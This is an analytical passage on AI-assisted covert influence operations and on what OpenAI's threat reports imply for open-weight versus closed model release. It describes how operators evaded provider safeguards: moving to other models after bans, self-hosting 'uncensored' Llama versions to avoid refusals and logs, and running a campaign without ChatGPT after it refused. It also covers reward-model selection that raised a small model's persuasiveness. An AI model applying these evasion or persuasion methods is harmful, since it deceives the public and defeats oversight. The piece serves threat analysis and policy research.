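AI probably made little difference in Dark Clark. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write up their work, and they could have forged an email and paid unwitting researchers without a language model. OpenAI compared the research centre to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet, two years before ChatGPT was released. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, much as other people do at work, and that it had helped get them caught. On this reading, the highest score in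 OpenAI's reports is weak evidence of AI's power to influence people.

OpenAI similarly said that both October cases resembled "complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. However, Dark Clark's operators may have made their audio with another developer's model, where OpenAI could not see it. Here too, the company has a commercial interest in playing down AI's effect.

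Linvill thought AI had mattered more in Bogus Bylines. It gave the Iranians articles that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which Linvill thought a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. This is plausible, because an editor who receives a pitch from a stranger has little to judge it by except the writing, and can easily turn down a supposed Western journalist who writes awkward English.

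If Linvill is right, better writing can help an operation with distribution when an editor decides what readers see. The Iranians used ChatGPT for their pitches as well as their articles. This would qualify what OpenAI's Nimmo said in 2024, as reported by KQED, that AI did not help operators with distribution, their main challenge. His argument still holds for an operator posting from an account with no followers.

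However, nobody has tested Linvill's explanation. A test would need both the pitches that editors accepted and those they rejected, and ideally some that Iranian operators had written without AI. Fluent prose does not seem to have been enough by itself. The Iranian operators of STORM-2035 also had ChatGPT write articles, but published them on their own websites, where apparently nobody shared them. Bogus Bylines instead approached existing outlets. AI may be why this worked, but some of these outlets might have accepted clumsier articles, and Daily Kos would have let the operators post them anyway.

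### Real outlets and fake accounts

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found from the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed by October 2026 that those landing content in real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. The cases above fit that pattern. In both Sponsored Discontent and Bogus Bylines, the operators published articles and posted comments, and the articles reached further.

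The Breakout Scale can't independently support this lesson, because the lesson is partly built into its scoring. Mainstream coverage is the test for Category 4, so comparing scores will favour planted articles even if fake accounts have more readers.

Audience figures would be better evidence, but few exist for the planted articles. OpenAI could not measure engagement with the articles in Sponsored Discontent, and those in Bogus Bylines often drew little reaction. Many of the planted articles may have had fewer readers than Fish Food's most popular tweet, which had over 150,000 views.

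The stronger argument for OpenAI's lesson is that other people are more likely to repeat a news article than a post from an unknown account. The clearest example is the Bandera story, which spread from a Peruvian school to the Polish press and then to a member of the European Parliament. Readers may also trust a familiar outlet more than an anonymous account, although nobody measured that in these cases.

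Planted material can also be harder to remove. OpenAI can ban the accounts used to write an article, but it has no control over the site that published it. The invented journalist's posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR reported on them, and the Burke Institute was still adding to its website a week after OpenAI exposed it.

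## What the evidence says about open-weight and closed models

OpenAI's reports bear on whether AI developers should let anyone download their strongest models. One argument for open release is that operators reached few people even with some of the best closed models, so open-weight models, which tend to be weaker, should add little to the danger. An argument against it is that OpenAI dealt with these operations by keeping logs, having its models refuse some requests and banning accounts, and a developer can do none of this once an operator runs the model on their own machine.

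These arguments weaken each other. If bans and refusals work, they may have helped keep the operations small, and operators who avoid them might reach more people. If they don't work, the low reach is better evidence of what AI can do for operators, but closed access offers less protection.

### After the bans

The A2Z operation is the best evidence that bans can disrupt influence operations. OpenAI cut off the operators' access to its models in early June 2024. According to OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024), the social media accounts the company had identified then stopped posting for the whole of the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. OpenAI said this was because the operators had relied on its models at so many steps that one ban disrupted most of their work.

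The timing is consistent with the ban having had an effect, but OpenAI also told other companies about the network, so the ban may not be the only cause. Few people would probably have read the network's propaganda during the elections anyway. The most popular A2Z account that OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and no Facebook post it saw had more than 36 reactions. OpenAI still ranked A2Z at the top of Category 2 because real people sometimes replied to its comments, if only to disagree.

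Some of the accounts resumed posting in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models. This is displacement, in which operators switch to another model or method after a ban or refusal. In October 2025, OpenAI linked the people behind A2Z to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year. They had apparently moved to Anthropic's Claude, another closed model.

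The operators of Stop News returned to ChatGPT, but used it to generate far fewer images and more scripts for short videos. In the most elaborate cases, they had ChatGPT write a script in Russian. They then split the script into two-sentence pieces, asked for a video prompt for each piece, and had ChatGPT translate the script into French. The pictures in one of the resulting TikTok videos matched the prompts, but another model had made them, and OpenAI could not confirm which.

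The operators' return shows that a ban may not keep such operators out for long, and suggests that they still found ChatGPT useful enough to risk another ban. Adding other models did not bring them a large audience. Their most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views and their least popular had 87, while their main X account for Africa had 172 followers.

### A refusal that did not stop the campaign

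In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help.

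At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, because OpenAI searched for a hashtag that the operators had launched, according to the report, and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv.

OpenAI did not establish which models the operators used instead, if any. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. In another report, the user wrote that local teams had tried two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. The claim was also about the province's wider work, which the user called "cyber special operations", rather than the Takaichi campaign in particular.

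Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. By late November, none of its versions of one YouTube video had more than four views. Most of the tweets and Pixiv posts had no engagement, and the most viewed Pixiv meme had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed some of the posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals may have limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

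The Takaichi part of the case fits the argument that open-weight models add little reach. But much of the wider programme was meant to silence Chinese dissidents, and harassment can work without a large audience. The user described flooding dissidents' posts with abuse, filing thousands of false reports against one critic, Hui Bo, and creating dozens of accounts that impersonated him. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that impostors appeared in searches for his name, although it could not confirm that the reports had caused the restriction. The user also claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up. Operators who want volume could get it from an open-weight model, and low view counts would be a poor measure of the harm.

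The case also shows that logs are useful when a refusal fails to stop a campaign. OpenAI learned about the campaign's progress because the user came back to have a report edited. If the user had also given that job to a local model, OpenAI would have seen only the rejected plan.

### Where the logs end

OpenAI had encountered this limit before, in a case it called Peer Review. The users, probably in China, wrote sales pitches for a tool that supposedly searched Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and passed them to the Chinese authorities. One user used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code mostly specified Meta's llama3.1:8b, a small open-weight model, run through Ollama, a program that lets people use models on their own computers.

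OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the code. It wrote that judging the impact would require information from others, including the operators of any open-source models involved. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers might be able to provide that information. But if the tool's owners ran Llama on their own computers, they were the operators and had no reason to help.

Peer Review was mainly a surveillance project. It generated a few social media comments, but OpenAI could not find them online. The project's users needed help from a closed model to set up an open-weight one, and this let OpenAI see part of the tool. OpenAI would lose that view once open-weight models were good enough to debug the code.

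### A propaganda site before and after AI

The fullest evidence from outside OpenAI concerns a group of Russian propaganda sites whose operators have used both open-weight and closed models. One of the sites, DC Weekly, posed as a Washington news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site had published and compared its articles from before and after it adopted AI on 20 September 2023.

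Before its operators began using AI, DC Weekly copied stories from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT with only minor changes. The operators then had AI score stories for importance and rewrite them, and told it what political slant to use. Many of the rewritten stories came from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators forgot to delete some of the model's notes, and one published article had a disclaimer attributing it to OpenAI's GPT-3, a closed model.

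The study covered 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. DC Weekly had published less in the two months before it adopted AI, so Wack and colleagues mainly used the busier period before that for comparison. Even compared with that period, daily output rose by a factor of 2.4 after the site adopted AI. The site also covered a wider range of topics and wrote more about crime and guns.

Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten per period. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copies of other outlets' work, which made this a fairly demanding test for the AI.

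The study comes closer than OpenAI's reports to measuring what AI adds, and it found more output at about the same quality. Some other change at DC Weekly in September 2023 could explain the result, though. The survey also didn't measure reach, because participants were given the articles to read.

DC Weekly did reach people, though. It helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the story on social media. That would be at least a Category 5 under the wording of the Breakout Scale. Wack and colleagues thought the rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look genuine, while the operators crafted the false stories with more care.

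The site complicates both arguments. It shows that people using a closed model could take part in a far-reaching operation before OpenAI had published any threat reports, and that closed access does not guarantee detection. The BBC and Clemson's researchers exposed the site in December 2023, and the public evidence that its operators used the model came from their own carelessness, not from OpenAI's logs.

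### CopyCop's own server

Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, named John Mark Dougan as DC Weekly's reported owner. Dougan, an American living in Moscow, denied that a later set of sites belonged to a Russian influence operation. Recorded Future calls the wider network CopyCop. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 websites that the network had set up that year, some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

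By then CopyCop's operators were very likely running their own models. In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the U.S. Treasury said that a Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, had built a server for AI tools with money from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU also helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The Treasury said the server was meant to avoid foreign web hosts that would block the activity, but did not name the models it ran.

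Recorded Future narrowed the candidates to two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. Dougan had spoken publicly about an uncensored Llama model, and a French television interview showed a script on his screen that called Ollama. One CopyCop article also included a stray note from the model giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to Llama 3 8B's cutoff of March 2023. Models are often wrong about their cutoffs, so the evidence for self-hosting is much stronger than the evidence for these particular versions.

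Nobody has shown that OpenAI banned Dougan or that a refusal drove him away, so this may not be displacement. In January 2025, he complained publicly that Western models were biased against Russia. He wanted to retrain them on articles from the Russian state news agency TASS, which is possible with an open-weight model but which closed developers would be unlikely to help with.

Recorded Future suspected that the uncensored models also made CopyCop's work worse, because removing refusals can leave a model less able to follow instructions. Several CopyCop sites published the model's confused replies in place of articles. But DC Weekly had published similar text when it was using OpenAI's model, so operators who did not read what they posted were also partly to blame.

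CopyCop reaches more people than most of the operations in OpenAI's reports. Recorded Future found that CopyCop's targeted stories regularly drew high engagement from real people, and credited pro-Russian influencers with promoting them. But Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found that the network's new mass-produced AI content had received little or no amplification by early June 2024, and that people had probably written the targeted content. Of 35 American-themed sites identified in 2025, only six had carried CopyCop's original stories or come up on social media.

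For text, this supports the view that open-weight models add little reach. An 8-billion-parameter model could fill hundreds of websites, but influencers brought the readers. The argument is weaker for video, because AI helped make some of the material that the influencers spread. Some of CopyCop's targeted stories used deepfakes, including one of a teenager accusing Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse.

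### Can a small open-weight model persuade as well?

The case for open release also assumes that a weaker model is less useful to a propagandist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with statements about it before and after. The persuasive effect was the difference in final opinion between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

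Larger models were generally more persuasive, but training could make up for smaller size. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. They had Llama 3.1 8B draft at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 percentage points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. It also made Llama's claims slightly less accurate.

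Using a reward model to select Llama's replies made it more persuasive, but fine-tuning it on successful conversations had no significant effect. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can be "fine-tuned" to match massive proprietary ones, which describes the result loosely.

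The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. An operator who copied the set-up exactly would need OpenAI's model to choose every reply, so OpenAI could log the conversations and ban the account. An open-weight reward model might work as well, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test one. The operator would also need thousands of conversations with people whose change of opinion had been measured. Closed models also became more persuasive, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points.

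Most influence operations publish posts and articles rather than hold such conversations. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A2Z's accounts sometimes exchanged a few comments with real people, but these exchanges were far more limited than the experiment's nine-minute conversations with paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether people would sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The experiment therefore weakens the assumption that small models persuade less, but it doesn't show how an operator would find people willing to have these conversations.

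### The operations OpenAI cannot see

Any conclusion from OpenAI's cases also depends on who gets caught. Careful operators have good reason to run their own models, and if they do, the reports will mostly describe the careless ones.

OpenAI's reports could be accurate about its own service and still understate what operators can achieve with AI. In an invented example, 100 influence operations use AI. Eighty use ChatGPT, and two of those get a story into real news media. The other 20 are run by more careful operators, who use open-weight models on their own servers, and eight of these operations succeed. OpenAI catches all 80 operations on its service and correctly reports that 2.5% reached the news. The rate is 10% across all 100 operations and 40% among the 20 that use open-weight models.

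Even the 40% figure would not prove that open-weight models were more dangerous, because careful operators might have done just as well with ChatGPT or without AI. The real bias could also run partly in the other direction, since OpenAI found many of its cases through leads from other investigators, who are more likely to notice operations that are already conspicuous.

Selection is less of a problem for outside investigators, who don't need OpenAI's logs. They start from websites and posts, which an influence operation has to make public if it wants an audience, whichever model it uses. Recorded Future found hundreds of CopyCop's sites this way, even though the operators had their own server. The network had more reach than most of OpenAI's cases, as one would expect given the selection problem, but most of that reach came from influencers and targeted stories rather than bulk text.

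That is one network, however, and its operators were careless. Investigators recognised that it used AI partly from text the operators had forgotten to delete, and Dougan discussed his models in public. If the operators of a large network proofread their text and kept quiet, outsiders might still expose them as propagandists, but would have trouble showing that they used AI or what it contributed.

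The October 2026 cases also weaken the argument for open release based on the low reach of the operations OpenAI has reported. If ChatGPT's fluent English helped the Iranians behind Bogus Bylines get past editors, a capable open-weight model could probably help other operators do the same without leaving logs for OpenAI to examine.

### Models already released

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models of its own, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Banning a ChatGPT account does not stop its owner from using them.

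Meta also can't recall the copies of Llama 3 that CopyCop probably uses, so a rule against new open-weight releases would only keep operators from getting better open models than they already have. Better models may matter little for filling fake news sites with articles, because an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 was good enough. They could matter more for convincing video or long conversations with individual people, but OpenAI's reports contain few cases of either.
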